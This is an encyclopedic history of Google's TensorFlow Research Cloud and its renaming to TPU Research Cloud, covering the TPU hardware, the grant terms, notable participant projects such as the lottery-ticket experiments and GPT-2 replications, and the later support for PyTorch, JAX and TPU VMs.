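# Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud and its renaming to TPU Research Cloud: a history

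## The May 2017 announcement: 1,000 free Cloud TPUs

The TPU Research Cloud (TRC) is a Google program that gives researchers free time on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips the company designs for neural network arithmetic. In return, the researchers share their results. Google announced the program in May 2017 as the TensorFlow Research Cloud (TFRC), named after TensorFlow, its software library for building and training neural networks. It renamed the program in 2021 or shortly before. Only the name changed. TFRC members automatically became TRC members, according to Google's *TPU Research Cloud* page.

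### The chips

Running a neural network mostly means doing a very large number of multiplications and additions. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums on. Running a trained network this way is called inference. Training comes first and takes far more computation. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, works out how much each weight contributed to it and adjusts all the weights slightly. It often repeats this many thousands of times.

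Google (2018) later explained that a special chip was worth building because neural network computation is nearly all dense linear algebra and tolerates low precision. The first TPU, which exploited both properties, went into Google's data centers in 2015. It served Search, Translate and Photos, and powered the Go program AlphaGo in its matches against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie. Google put its speed at 15 to 30 times that of the ordinary processors and graphics chips (GPUs) of its day (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*).

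But the first TPU could only run networks that other machines had trained, mainly because of its arithmetic. Sato (2018) explained in *Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) Overview (July 6, 2018)* that the chip had 65,536 multipliers, all for 8-bit integers. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values. That is usually enough for a trained network, because rounding its weights to the nearest of 256 levels barely changes its answers. But training makes tiny corrections to the weights, and a correction much smaller than the gap between levels rounds to zero.

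The second-generation TPU, which Google announced in 2017, uses floating point, which stores each number with its own scale. It multiplies in a 16-bit format called bfloat16 and adds up the products in 32 bits. Sato's slides compare bfloat16 with the usual 16-bit format, which has a maximum of 65,504 and cannot represent anything much below 0.00000006. Bfloat16 covers the same range as a 32-bit number, but in coarser steps, because it has seven bits for the digits instead of the usual format's ten.

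Training also needs more memory and moves more data, because it has to keep every layer's intermediate results until it has computed the corrections. The new chip used 16 GB of high-bandwidth memory, while its predecessor had relied on slower DDR3 (Oh, 2018, *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform*).

People, including Google, have used "TPU" for hardware of quite different sizes. The smallest unit relevant here is the core, a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers with some supporting circuitry. A second-generation chip has two cores. Four chips on one board make a device, which Google rented out as one "Cloud TPU". A pod is 64 devices on a fast dedicated network, or 256 chips and 512 cores by TechTarget's count. A slice is any part of a pod that a user takes as a unit. In Google Cloud's naming scheme, the last number is the number of cores, so v2-8 is a single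 second-generation device and v2-128 is a slice of 16 devices.

| Second-generation unit | Chips | Cores | Memory | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 2 | 16 GB | 45 teraflops |
| Device (v2-8) | 4 | 8 | 64 GB | 180 teraflops |
| Slice of 16 devices (v2-128) | 64 | 128 | 1,024 GB | 2.9 petaflops |
| Pod | 256 | 512 | 4,096 GB | 11.5 petaflops |

A teraflop here means a trillion arithmetic operations per second, and a petaflop is a thousand times that. Google published the speeds for the device and the pod, and the other two are calculated from those by division and multiplication. All four are peak speeds at low precision, and real programs seldom reach them.

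### The offer

Google published two posts on 17 May 2017, during Google I/O, its yearly developer conference. In the one about hardware, Google announced that second-generation TPUs would come to its cloud service, where customers could attach them to virtual machines of any size. ServerWatch's *Google Boosts Machine Learning with Cloud TPU Chips* attributes the post to the engineers Jeff Dean and Urs Hölzle. Their main example was a large translation model that had taken a full day to train on 32 of the best GPUs on the market and now took an afternoon on an eighth of a pod. That is eight devices, or 32 chips, so the comparison used equal numbers of GPUs and TPU chips. Near the end, Google promised machine-learning researchers 1,000 Cloud TPUs at no cost, on the grounds that many of the best researchers had nowhere near the computing power they needed.

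The other post, *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud* (Stone, 2017), set out the terms. Zak Stone was then product manager for TensorFlow, and O'Reilly later billed him at one of its conferences as the founder of TFRC. His post described a cluster of 1,000 Cloud TPUs, each with up to 180 teraflops and 64 GB of memory, for projects that might otherwise be impossible. Google would judge applications as they came in, looking for "the most creative and ambitious proposals". Successful applicants would get a limited amount of computing time and could apply again with other projects.

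Stone wrote that the program was "not limited to academia" and particularly encouraged people with non-traditional backgrounds to apply. Google asked participants to publish what they did with the machines, whether as a peer-reviewed paper, open-source code or a blog post, and Stone set no deadline. Google also asked them to give concrete feedback on both the program and the Cloud TPU platform. Finally, it expected them to "imagine a future in which ML acceleration is abundant" and develop new kinds of models in anticipation of it. The current terms, as listed in Google's *FAQ*, keep the publication and feedback requirements almost word for word but omit the third expectation.

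Businesses that wanted to keep their work private had a separate option, the Cloud TPU Alpha program. Stone recommended it for training proprietary models, processing industrial-scale datasets and answering live requests in a product. Company researchers could also apply to TFRC if they meant to publish their work.

The feedback clause suggests that Google also wanted to benefit from the program. It was about to sell a new kind of machine that few people outside the company had programmed, and several hundred ambitious researchers could help it find problems. Stone did not state this motive, which is inferred from the terms.

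Stone listed "familiar TensorFlow programming interfaces" among the benefits, but researchers who didn't already use TensorFlow had to adopt it to use the chips, until Google opened them to other libraries some years later. Even TensorFlow users had few options at first. Sato, answering common questions in June 2018, told users that they could program a Cloud TPU only through one TensorFlow component, TPUEstimator, and advised them to start from Google's sample models. Oh reported in February 2018 that some built-in TensorFlow operations were missing, and that specific limitations applied to training recurrent networks, reinforcement-learning models and generative adversarial networks. Those were all busy areas of research at the time, so a free device was much more useful for training image classifiers than for work on, say, game-playing agents.

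### How much computing it was

The 1,000 promised devices, at 180 teraflops each, would total 180 petaflops. A pod at the time had 64 devices and 11.5 petaflops, so the cluster would equal about 15.6 pods. It would have 4,000 chips and 64,000 GB of memory.

*TPUs Go Public on Google Cloud* (Feldman, 2018) put the peak performance of Nvidia's V100, the best GPU then available for this work, at about 120 teraflops. On paper, then, Google was offering the equivalent of 1,500 V100s. The comparison is rough because it uses peak figures, and it covers the whole pool, which no single researcher would have had to themselves. Neither post explained whether Google had wired the 1,000 devices together as pods or would hand them out one at a time.

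Some reposts of the announcement put the cluster at 44 petaflops instead of 180, most likely because someone mistook the 1,000 Cloud TPUs for 1,000 chips. A pod's 11.5 petaflops divided among its 256 chips comes to 44.9 teraflops per chip, so 1,000 chips would provide 44.9 petaflops, or 44 with the decimal dropped. This explanation is an inference from the numbers, but the mistake would have been easy to make because Google's hardware post called each four-chip device a "TPU". The 180-petaflop figure is more reliable because it follows directly from what Google published.

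### When the program began

Accounts date the launch anywhere from May 2017 to 2018, largely because they refer to different events. Google announced the program on 17 May 2017 in a post by Stone. The date of 23 May, which also appears, comes from the version on Google's Korean developer blog, *Introducing TensorFlow Research Cloud* (2017). Applications had not yet opened when Stone's post appeared. It linked to a form where people could ask to be notified when they did and, optionally, describe their computing needs.

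Eight months later, little had visibly changed. In its January 2018 review of the previous year, Google wrote that it had "unveiled" TFRC, and it still directed interested readers to a form where they could sign up to learn more. Google also hoped to enable "many more" engineers and researchers to use TPUs in 2018, which implies that some already did. In February 2018, InfoQ's *Google Cloud TPU for Machine Learning Acceleration is Now Available in Beta* described an initial period in which only a limited group of developers and researchers had access. Feldman, writing the same month, named two early customers, the ride-hailing company Lyft and the investment firm Two Sigma, but both were businesses, and neither report links any early user to TFRC.

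Google opened Cloud TPUs to paying customers in general on 12 February 2018, as a public beta. The Next Platform remarked that until then, much of the talk about the second-generation chip had been just talk. Supplies were limited, and customers had to request a quota for the number of devices they could use. Google Cloud's *Getting started with Cloud TPUs* (2019) says that Google made TPUs available to its cloud customers in 2017, which may refer to the alpha program or just to the year of the announcement. The beta post and that week's press reports are better evidence for when paying customers in general got access, and they support the February 2018 date.

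The earliest TFRC participant with a known date is Wisdom d'Almeida, who used the machines to train models that write radiology reports from chest X-rays. In Google's *Researcher Spotlight*, a page of testimonials, d'Almeida recalls joining in 2018, without giving a month. No known public source records when applications opened or who the first researchers were. The first grants could have come at almost any point between the May 2017 announcement and the end of 2018, though the January 2018 sign-up form makes the later part of that range look more likely.

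### What the free devices were worth

During the beta, Google charged $6.50 per device per hour, billed by the second. AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018) takes this price from Google's own post. At that rate, a customer would have paid about $57 million to run 1,000 devices continuously for a year. That figure is an upper limit on the value of the offer, because Google's own costs were presumably much lower and a shared pool is never busy all the time.

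Observers disagreed about whether $6.50 an hour was a good price. Feldman thought it looked like a pretty good deal next to Nvidia's older P100, which Google rented out at $1.46 an hour for roughly 20 teraflops at half precision. By those figures, a dollar bought about twice as much peak speed on the TPU. AI Impacts, a research group that tracks the cost of computing, calculated that renting one device for three years would cost $171,000 and concluded that the cheapest GPUs, and even the cheapest cloud computing, gave more for the money. For researchers with a TFRC grant, the price mattered mainly as a guide to what the same work would cost once the grant ran out.

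In June 2018, *Cloud TPU now offers preemptible pricing and global availability* (Saeta, 2018) announced "preemptible" devices at 70% below the normal price. Google can shut these devices down at any time if it needs the capacity elsewhere, according to Google Cloud's *Preemptible TPUs* documentation. A training run survives a shutdown only if the program regularly saves its state in a checkpoint and can resume from the last one, which TensorFlow could already do. By Saeta's figures, the cost of training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch fell from about $25 to $7.50.

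## How the TensorFlow Research Cloud worked, 2018 to 2020

By late October 2019, more than 26,000 people had contacted Google about TFRC, and Google had admitted more than 1,250 researchers. Zak Stone gave both figures on 30 October at TensorFlow World, a conference for TensorFlow users. His talk, *Great TensorFlow Research Cloud projects from around the world* (Stone, 2019), is the fullest known public account of the program's early years. The transcript that circulates online is a repost with some errors, such as putting 40 TPU chips on a board that holds four. But the conference's abstract confirms one of the talk's main figures, that Google had made more than 1,000 devices available for free.

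Google had admitted 1,250 researchers, about 5% of the 26,000 people who had made contact. The acceptance rate is unknown because Stone described the 26,000 only as interested, and no known public source gives the number who completed an application. Stone also asked anyone still waiting for an answer to write again, so part of the gap was probably a backlog. Near the end of the talk, Stone referred to "thousands of researchers" working on TFRC, which may have been loose speech or may have included colleagues of the people Google had admitted. The figure of 1,250 is more specific and probably more accurate.

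Stone credited the program with more than 30 academic papers by then, about one for every 40 researchers. Participants could also share their work as code or blog posts, so most may have shared something even if they hadn't published a paper.

### What participants got

Stone invited everyone in the room or watching online to apply with the code TFWORLD. They would start with five regular Cloud TPU devices and 20 preemptible ones, free for several months. At 2018 rates, a paying customer would have spent about $51,000 a month to run all 25 continuously, if they were second-generation devices. People who reached this quota could ask the TFRC team for more. Stone promised only that the team would do its best, but said "a lot more" might be possible, including access to pods.

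Google had also recently added some third-generation devices to the pool. A v3 device had a peak speed of 420 teraflops, more than twice that of a v2 device, and 128 GB of memory, twice as much. Stone thought the extra memory mattered most for the large language models of the day, such as BERT and GPT-2. A v3 pod exceeded 100 petaflops, about nine times the speed of a v2 pod, and needed liquid cooling. At least one participant was using v3 hardware by early June 2019, several months before the talk.

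Three participants who had started with little computing power described their projects on stage. Wisdom d'Almeida, then a master's student in India, trained the radiology models on a laptop before getting access to TFRC. The project then used an estimated 8,000 or more hours of TPU time. Victor Dibia, a research engineer at Cloudera, trained a network on about 9,300 photographs of African masks until it could generate pictures of new ones. Dibia ran about 200 experiments and estimated that, once the bugs were fixed, a couple of weeks' work took one or two days.

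### Pruning larger networks

The biggest user Stone described was Jonathan Frankle of MIT, who works on pruning, the removal of unnecessary weights from a neural network. Researchers normally prune a network after training it, so pruning doesn't reduce the computation needed for training. Frankle and Michael Carbin had proposed that an untrained network already contains a much smaller subnetwork that could learn the same task equally well by itself. They called this the lottery ticket hypothesis. To find such a subnetwork, they trained the full network, deleted the weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again, usually over many rounds. Their paper won a best paper award, but according to Stone, Frankle had tested only small networks because he couldn't afford to test larger ones.

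In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues used TFRC's machines to try the method on much larger image classifiers. They trained more than 600 networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The original method, which set the surviving weights back to their starting values, failed at this scale, and the subnetworks did no better than ones with random starting values. But the method worked if they rewound the weights to their values from a few epochs (passes through the data) into training. With ResNet-50, which they normally trained for 90 epochs, they could delete 70% of the weights at once, rewind to epoch 4 and still reach full accuracy. By deleting weights in several rounds and rewinding to epoch 6, they could remove 80%.

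Stone told the audience that Frankle had removed 80% at epoch 4, which seems to combine the two results. He also called this a real saving in computing, but Frankle and colleagues were more careful. They still had to train the whole network at least once to find which weights to delete, and they had no efficient way to avoid this. The pruned network would not necessarily run faster on ordinary hardware either, because the deleted weights were scattered throughout it. Their findings were mainly about how networks train.

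Frankle estimated that he had used at least 40,000 hours of Cloud TPU time, equivalent to running a single device for more than four and a half years. At the 2018 list price of $6.50 an hour for regular v2 devices, a customer would have paid $260,000 for 40,000 hours. That figure is not Google's own cost, and any preemptible hours would have been much cheaper.

The 600 networks probably account for only a small part of this time. Training ResNet-50 once cost about $25 in 2018, so $260,000 would have paid for roughly 10,000 such runs. This fits Stone's description of how Frankle worked. Frankle had connected a Google spreadsheet to scripts, so that adding a row started an experiment and the results later appeared in the same row. By the time of the talk, the spreadsheet had thousands of rows. In a testimonial Google later published, Frankle wrote that the program had been his group's primary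 research infrastructure for several projects, and that it let them repeat each experiment many times under different settings, which few academic groups could have paid for.

### Translation for southern African languages

Jade Abbott's project was much smaller. Abbott worked for Retro Rabbit, a South African company, and researched machine translation as a hobby. She had been renting GPUs from a cloud provider, which she said cost an arm and a leg. With a workshop deadline two or three weeks away, she asked TFRC for help, and experiments that had taken days now took a couple of hours.

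In *A Focus on Neural Machine Translation for African Languages*, Martinus and Abbott (2019) trained models to translate from English into five of South Africa's official languages. The training data came from translated government documents and was small and, for isiZulu, full of errors. For each language they compared an older design, ConvS2S, with the Transformer, the design behind most later language models. They trained the Transformers on a TPU. Soon afterwards, *Benchmarking Neural Machine Translation for Southern African Languages* (Martinus and Abbott, 2019) reported scores on a new test set of 500 sentences that professional translators had prepared, and thanked TFRC for the machines.

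The scores below use BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Target language | Sentence pairs | ConvS2S, first test | Transformer, first test | Transformer, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 53,172 | 25.04 | 35.26 | 20.60 |
| isiZulu | 26,728 | 1.79 | 3.33 | 1.34 |
| Northern Sotho | 30,777 | 12.18 | 24.16 | 10.94 |
| Setswana | 123,868 | 26.36 | 28.07 | 15.60 |
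| Xitsonga | 193,587 | 37.45 | 49.74 | 17.98 |

The Transformer did better in every language, but its scores fell sharply on the new test. A likely reason is that the first test's sentences came from the same government documents as the training data and had similar wording. The isiZulu translations were useless on both tests; one, for example, mentioned "disease" in a sentence about the provincial treasury.

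At the conference, Abbott reported almost double the BLEU score for Setswana, apparently compared with older statistical methods. Neither paper shows such a gain for Setswana. In the first paper, only Northern Sotho's score nearly doubles, and only compared with ConvS2S. The project's more lasting contribution was probably the code and results it gave other researchers to build on. Martinus and Abbott published both because earlier work on these languages had rarely included either, which made it impossible to compare methods. Abbott also co-led Masakhane, a larger project to encourage research on African languages.

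### A student's copy of GPT-2

The program's most controversial use in these years began with OpenAI's decision not to release its full GPT-2 model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 in February 2019. The network had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 GB of text from the internet. It could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only a much smaller version. It knew that some researchers could build their own copy, but expected few organizations to be able to at first. In May it released a medium-sized version as part of a plan to publish progressively larger ones.

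Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced on 6 June 2019 that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 (*Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy, 2019). He had no funding and had never used TPUs before. TFRC first gave him several single v2 devices. Whenever he ran short, he casually mentioned it to the TFRC team, and to his surprise they usually gave him what he asked for. He later got a v2-256 slice and then a preemptible v3-512 slice, on which he trained the large model for about a week, with interruptions.

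A v3-512 slice has 64 devices and a peak speed of about 27 petaflops, more than twice that of an entire v2 pod. Leahy believed it was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used, and a later estimate supports this. Willison, in *13 posts tagged “gpt-2”*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 32 v3 TPUs for a week. At $8 an hour for each TPU, Karpathy put the cost at about $43,000. He called them chips, but the price was probably for a whole device, since even a v2 device had cost $6.50. At that rate, a week on Leahy's slice would have cost about $86,000 before any discount for preemptible machines.

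Leahy had already released a model slightly larger than OpenAI's medium-sized version. He planned to release the full-sized one on 1 July and published an essay defending the plan. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), posted on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the essay as an 11,000-word argument that, among other things, releasing this technology might help people deal better with misinformation. Leahy invited objections and promised to change his plan if they persuaded him.

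OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately. He talked for about an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, who told him more about the possible dangers and how much debate there had been inside the company. He found them respectful but still meant to release the model. The argument that changed his mind came from a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, and had little to do with GPT-2 itself. Leahy now reasoned that somebody would someday build a model that really was dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then. If they punished anyone who delayed a release, they would all end up cutting corners on safety.

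Leahy announced on 13 June that he would keep the model private, only a week after the original announcement, according to his list of posts. He still stood by most of what he had written in the essay.

By then he also knew that the copy was poor. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (Leahy, 2019), he compared the two models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model's predictions are. A perplexity of 20 is like an even choice among 20 words. On one standard test, OpenAI's model scored 8.63 and Leahy's scored 109.47. On two others, his scores were more than two and more than five times OpenAI's. His early measurements had looked better partly because he had let training data leak into the test data. He doubted that the model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. But somebody might have used it to build a better one sooner, and releasing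 it would have weakened his argument about norms.

Some people on LessWrong thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before setting a public deadline. Others replied that the publicity had helped, and Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have talked to Leahy without it. One commenter dismissed the final decision as purely symbolic, since the model was too weak to do harm, and Leahy accepted that it was largely symbolic.

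### Who decided

Leahy wrote that the TFRC team had not required "any kind of rigorous, formal qualifications, applications or similar". He mentions no discussion of how people might misuse the model, and it is unclear whether the team knew exactly what he was training when it gave him the slice. One student's experience can't establish a general policy, but it is consistent with Stone's later invitation to write in and ask. *How I (almost) replicated OpenAI’s GPT-2 (124M version)* (2020) reports another such grant, a 128-core v3 slice for a personal research project on more efficient language models.

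People who cared most about access saw this informality as a strength. Stone told the conference that talent is spread evenly around the world but opportunity isn't, and that TFRC was meant to change that. A committee that looked for academic records would probably have rejected Leahy. Without programs like this, only well-funded organizations could have studied models of GPT-2's size or checked one another's claims about them.

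But OpenAI's plan depended on GPT-2 being expensive and difficult to copy, and TFRC removed much of the expense. As a result, whoever had asked for the machines decided whether to release a full-sized copy. Leahy took advice and decided not to release his, but other participants released theirs.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released *OpenGPT-2*, a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, later in 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its own. Two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language modeling did most of the work, using TFRC computing time they valued at about $50,000. Their model came close to OpenAI's on most tests. They argued that so many people could now copy GPT-2 that secrecy offered little protection, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. They had tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers without success,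 whereas Leahy had heard from OpenAI at once. They thanked TFRC and added that Google's help did not mean it endorsed their views.

TFRC probably brought forward the release of a full-sized model by a few months at most. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet released a full-sized version. In November, OpenAI published its own 1.5-billion-parameter model as the last stage of its plan. A few months could matter much more for a more dangerous model, which was essentially the argument that had persuaded Leahy.

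### Extra costs and technical problems

TFRC covered only the TPUs. Participants still paid Google's normal prices for storage and for the ordinary virtual machines that controlled the TPUs, although Stone said that TPUs made up the overwhelming majority of the cost of most such projects. Leahy spent €600 to €800 of his own money on building the dataset, testing the code and running experiments. His instructions for *GPT2*, the code he published, put the cost of the dataset alone at about €500. They also warned that anyone training on TPUs had to keep the data in Google's cloud storage because of how Google connected the machines. These sums were very small compared with the value of the computing time, but they could still deter a student.

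The software took up far more of Leahy's time. He put about 200 hours into the project, many of them spent learning TensorFlow and finding out by trial and error what would run on TPUs. He called Google's documentation a Kafkaesque nightmare of overlapping articles, many of them possibly out of date. If a model was too large for the TPU's memory, the program might stop with only the error message "Socket Closed", which could also mean several other things.

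Leahy's favorite example came from the start of the project, when he had only single devices and wanted to combine them. According to TensorFlow's documentation, the TPUClusterResolver component would accept a list of TPUs. Leahy tested his code thoroughly on one device, but the program crashed when he gave the component a list of two. After hours of looking for his own mistake, he read TensorFlow's source code and found that Google had never implemented the feature. The workaround was to use a slice, so a participant who needed more than one device for a single model had to ask TFRC for a larger machine.

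Code that worked on one device could fail on a slice for obscure reasons, and Leahy had to switch off the part of his program that evaluated the model during training. TPUs also needed every batch of data to have a fixed size, which made them a poor fit for much reinforcement learning. Both Leahy and Dibia had trouble feeding data to the chips. Dibia needed about 60 experiments to track down one such error, nearly a third of the mask project's total.

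Leahy was still enthusiastic about the hardware, and once he had worked everything out, he found developing on Google's cloud "an extremely positive experience". He never found out why his model was so much worse than OpenAI's. In June 2019 he thought he had identified the causes and could easily fix them, but according to the later instructions for his code, it does not match GPT-2's performance and he had been unable to find a bug.

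## Other frameworks, direct access and the new name, 2020 to 2021

Leahy had to learn TensorFlow in 2019 because Cloud TPUs supported little else. Feldman had pointed out this weakness in February 2018, when Google first put the chips on sale. He argued that Google would have to support more frameworks (the libraries people use to build and train neural networks) and offer more ready-made models if it wanted to rely less on other companies' chips. Over the next three years Google opened the chips to PyTorch and JAX, let users log in to the machines that controlled them, and dropped TensorFlow from the program's name.

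### PyTorch and JAX

Facebook's AI researchers introduced PyTorch in 2016, and it became popular partly because its code looks like ordinary Python. Many users were frustrated that they couldn't run it on Google's chips, according to Synced's *PyTorch / XLA Library Reaches General Availability on Google Cloud*. In 2019 engineers from Facebook, Google and Salesforce announced a joint project to connect PyTorch to the chips. In September 2020 Google declared the result, PyTorch/XLA, ready for general use.

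XLA is Google's compiler for linear algebra. PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, but a TPU works best when it receives a long sequence of operations prepared in advance. PyTorch/XLA therefore records operations until the program needs a result, then passes the whole sequence to XLA, which translates it into a single TPU program and merges steps where it can. Training repeats nearly the same sequence thousands of times, so the slow compilation usually happens only at the start. XLA has to compile again if the shape of the data changes.

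Some PyTorch operations had no TPU version. Wiley explained in *PyTorch / XLA now generally available on Cloud TPUs* that PyTorch/XLA ran these on the computer's ordinary processor (CPU) instead. The program still worked, but its data had to travel to the CPU and back, so one unsupported operation in the wrong place could slow the whole training run. PyTorch/XLA also generated a report that helped users find such bottlenecks.

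Wiley, a product director at Google, wrote that most standard PyTorch programs would need only minimal changes. Jonathan Frankle, the heavy TFRC user from MIT, said in a quotation for the same post that he had run thousands of experiments with barely any changes to his usual way of working. But Shawn Presser, a programmer who had joined TFRC in 2019, recalled in *How do I get started with JAX on TPU VMs?* (Presser, 2021) wasting far too much time trying to get PyTorch to work properly on TPUs. By October 2020, Presser was ready to spend a year building an imitation of PyTorch on top of TensorFlow instead. Frankle may have had an easier time because he worked largely with standard image classifiers such as ResNet-50, for which Google provided a tutorial.

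Google developed JAX, which used XLA from the start. A JAX user writes numerical functions with almost the same commands as NumPy, the usual Python library for arrays of numbers, and then applies JAX's transformations to them. One transformation produces a new function that calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, which training requires. Another compiles a function for the TPU. JAX runs the function once with placeholders that have the shape of the real arrays but no values, records the operations and passes the record to XLA. Other transformations divide the work among many chips. To look for a bug, a user can skip compilation and have JAX run the operations one by one on real numbers.

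### Logging in to the machine

A TPU can't run by itself. It needs a host, an ordinary server that loads programs and data onto the chips. Until 2021, Google did not let users log in to the host, so a training run worked roughly like this:

1. The user rented a separate virtual machine and started the training program there.
2. The program sent its instructions across the data center's network to the host, using gRPC, a system that lets a program on one computer call functions on another.
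3. The host loaded the compiled work onto the chips and supplied them with data, typically from Google's cloud storage.
4. The host sent the results back across the network.

The network link slowed processing, as SiliconANGLE's *Google previews Cloud TPU virtual machines for AI and scientific workloads* (2021) noted. It also made failures on the host hard to investigate, because the user couldn't look inside and might learn only that the connection had broken. This is probably why Leahy kept seeing "Socket Closed" when his model ran out of memory.

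On 1 June 2021 Google announced Cloud TPU VMs, a new design in which the user's virtual machine ran on the host. The user had root access, meaning full control over the machine's software. The training program also ran on the host and reached the chips through a local library, libtpu, without going over a network. A slice still had many hosts, one for every four chips, but the user could log in to all of them.

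Spiridonov (2021), in *New Cloud TPU VMs make training your ML models on TPUs easier*, wrote that some customers had been using TPU VMs since October 2020. The June 2021 release was a preview for v2 and v3 hardware in two regions. Google had opened access slightly earlier, announcing in a notice dated 26 May on its sign-up page for JAX users that TPU VMs were already publicly available.

After the change, users could test a program line by line on one device before moving it to a slice. They could also install whatever they liked on the host, keep data on its local disk and use their own code to prepare that data for the chips. This could save money, because customers with large slices had sometimes needed many extra virtual machines to supply data. Research Cloud participants, who had to pay for the separate machine that controlled their TPUs, presumably saved a little as well. However,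 Google still tells participants in the program's FAQ to expect to use a small virtual machine to drive their TPUs, which seems to describe the old design.

Alex Barron of Gridspace, a company that analyzes phone calls, said in Google's post that training immediately ran twice as fast on TPUs of the same size. Google chose this quotation to promote the product, and Barron gave no details of the models or of what had limited their speed before. A doubling is plausible if the chips had been spending half their time waiting for data. A program that already kept the chips busy would have gained much less, and Spiridonov said only that users "may" see an improvement.

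Because libtpu was available to everyone, other programmers could connect their own software to the chips. The developers of Julia, a programming language popular in scientific computing, started work on a new version of their TPU support. Sandbox@Alphabet, a team at Google's parent company, used up to 2,048 TPU cores to simulate a 40-qubit quantum computer, which meant tracking about a trillion numbers. *Large Scale Distributed Linear Algebra With Tensor Processing Units*, a December 2021 paper, thanks both this team and the Research Cloud. By then, the program was supporting work on large matrix calculations as well as machine learning.

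### Before and after

Presser's guide, published the same month as Google's announcement, describes what the changes meant to a participant. In almost two years of using TPUs with TensorFlow, Presser had learned not to expect even basic things to work on the first try. But a small GPT-2 program written in JAX started learning as soon as Presser ran it on a TPU VM. Presser then paused it in the middle of a calculation with Python's standard debugger, typed an array's name to see its values, and added two arrays with a plus sign. Presser had long hoped to do this on TPUs, though Python programmers take it for granted elsewhere.

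The host itself had 96 CPU cores and 335 GB of memory. Presser suggested using it to run a web server or a database, and reported that it could build TensorFlow from source in 20 to 30 minutes. Leahy had been unable to combine two devices in 2019, but it was now possible to train one GPT model on eight separate v2-8 devices by putting each layer on a different device and coordinating them with Ray, a library for running programs across several machines.

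Presser's only real obstacle was Google's command-line tool, which needed an extra component to work with TPU VMs. The guide is openly enthusiastic and includes a short piece of fan fiction about JAX. Presser started using JAX and TPU VMs at the same time, so readers can't tell from it how much each helped.

Getting into the program was still easy. According to Presser, applicants would probably hear back within a few hours and get 30 days of access, which the support team would almost certainly extend on request. Presser urged people to apply even if they only wanted to play around, and had never seen the team fail to solve a problem in almost two years.

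Google also gave away some TPU time through a partner, Hugging Face, which distributes open-source AI models and software. Hugging Face's *Community week using JAX/Flax for NLP & CV* offered teams a free v3-8 VM from 7 to 14 July 2021 and guaranteed access for the first 400 participants. Flax is a neural network library built on JAX. Patrick von Platen of Hugging Face said in Google's June post that a single v3-8 could train the base-sized version of BERT from scratch in less than a day, so a week was long enough for a serious project.

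### The new name

Presser told readers that TRC was TFRC's "new name", then kept calling it TFRC out of habit. An early version of the program's page also mentioned the old name, but Google has since removed it. No dated announcement is known, but other documents narrow down when the name changed.

In April 2021, *CodeTrans*, a paper on language models for computer code, still thanked the "TFRC Team" and acknowledged a TensorFlow Research Cloud grant. Google's notice of 26 May invited people to join the TPU Research Cloud and gave members a new support address beginning with "trc". On 4 June, Aran Komatsuzaki thanked "TFRC/TRC" for the machines used to train GPT-J, a new language model.

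Google therefore most likely changed the name between April and late May 2021. Neither limit is completely firm, because *CodeTrans* may have used an old name out of habit, as Presser did, and Google may have edited its notice after the date at the top. Later recollections don't narrow this range, because people often applied the new name to earlier events. For example, EleutherAI (2021) wrote in July that Leahy had received TPUs "through TRC" for his work on GPT-2, although the program was called TFRC in 2019.

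Google did not explain the new name on the page. It probably made the change because the old name had become misleading, since the new page offered a choice of TensorFlow, PyTorch, Julia and JAX. Frankle was already running thousands of experiments in PyTorch by September 2020, so the name changed well after the software did. Google's earliest known use of the new name is in the notice that opened TPU VMs to the public, so the company may have timed the two changes to coincide.

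Google had also added to the terms since 2017. Participants now had to accept its general terms and conditions, acknowledge its privacy policy and "conduct their research in accordance with the Google AI principles". Google first published these principles in 2018, a year after the original offer, as commitments about its own work, including avoiding unfair bias and not building weapons. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reports on training for the company's own staff, such as a course on unfair bias that more than 10,000 had taken.

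The earliest known statement of the requirement is on the early TRC page, which is undated. Google could have introduced it with the new name or at any time in the previous three years. Neither the page nor the FAQ explains how Google would judge whether an outside researcher had broken the principles, or what it would do if one had.

### GPT-J

GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, was an early product of both JAX and TPU VMs. Ben Wang and Komatsuzaki released it on 4 June 2021, three days after Google announced TPU VMs. Wang wrote the code and ran the experiments, and Komatsuzaki proposed the project and planned the model's design. They worked with EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who had met on the chat service Discord in 2020 and wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. Leahy, one of the volunteers, still had access to a generous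 number of TPUs.

The group's first attempt, GPT-Neo, depended on TensorFlow and on Mesh TensorFlow, an add-on for splitting large models among many chips. In its history of that year, EleutherAI called this a "terrible price" for free machines. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave promised the group GPUs, and its members happily started writing new software for them. They released GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters that March. But a worldwide GPU shortage delayed the new hardware, so the group used its spare TPUs to train GPT-J. Getting the TPUs to work was still a struggle, but JAX made it much shorter.

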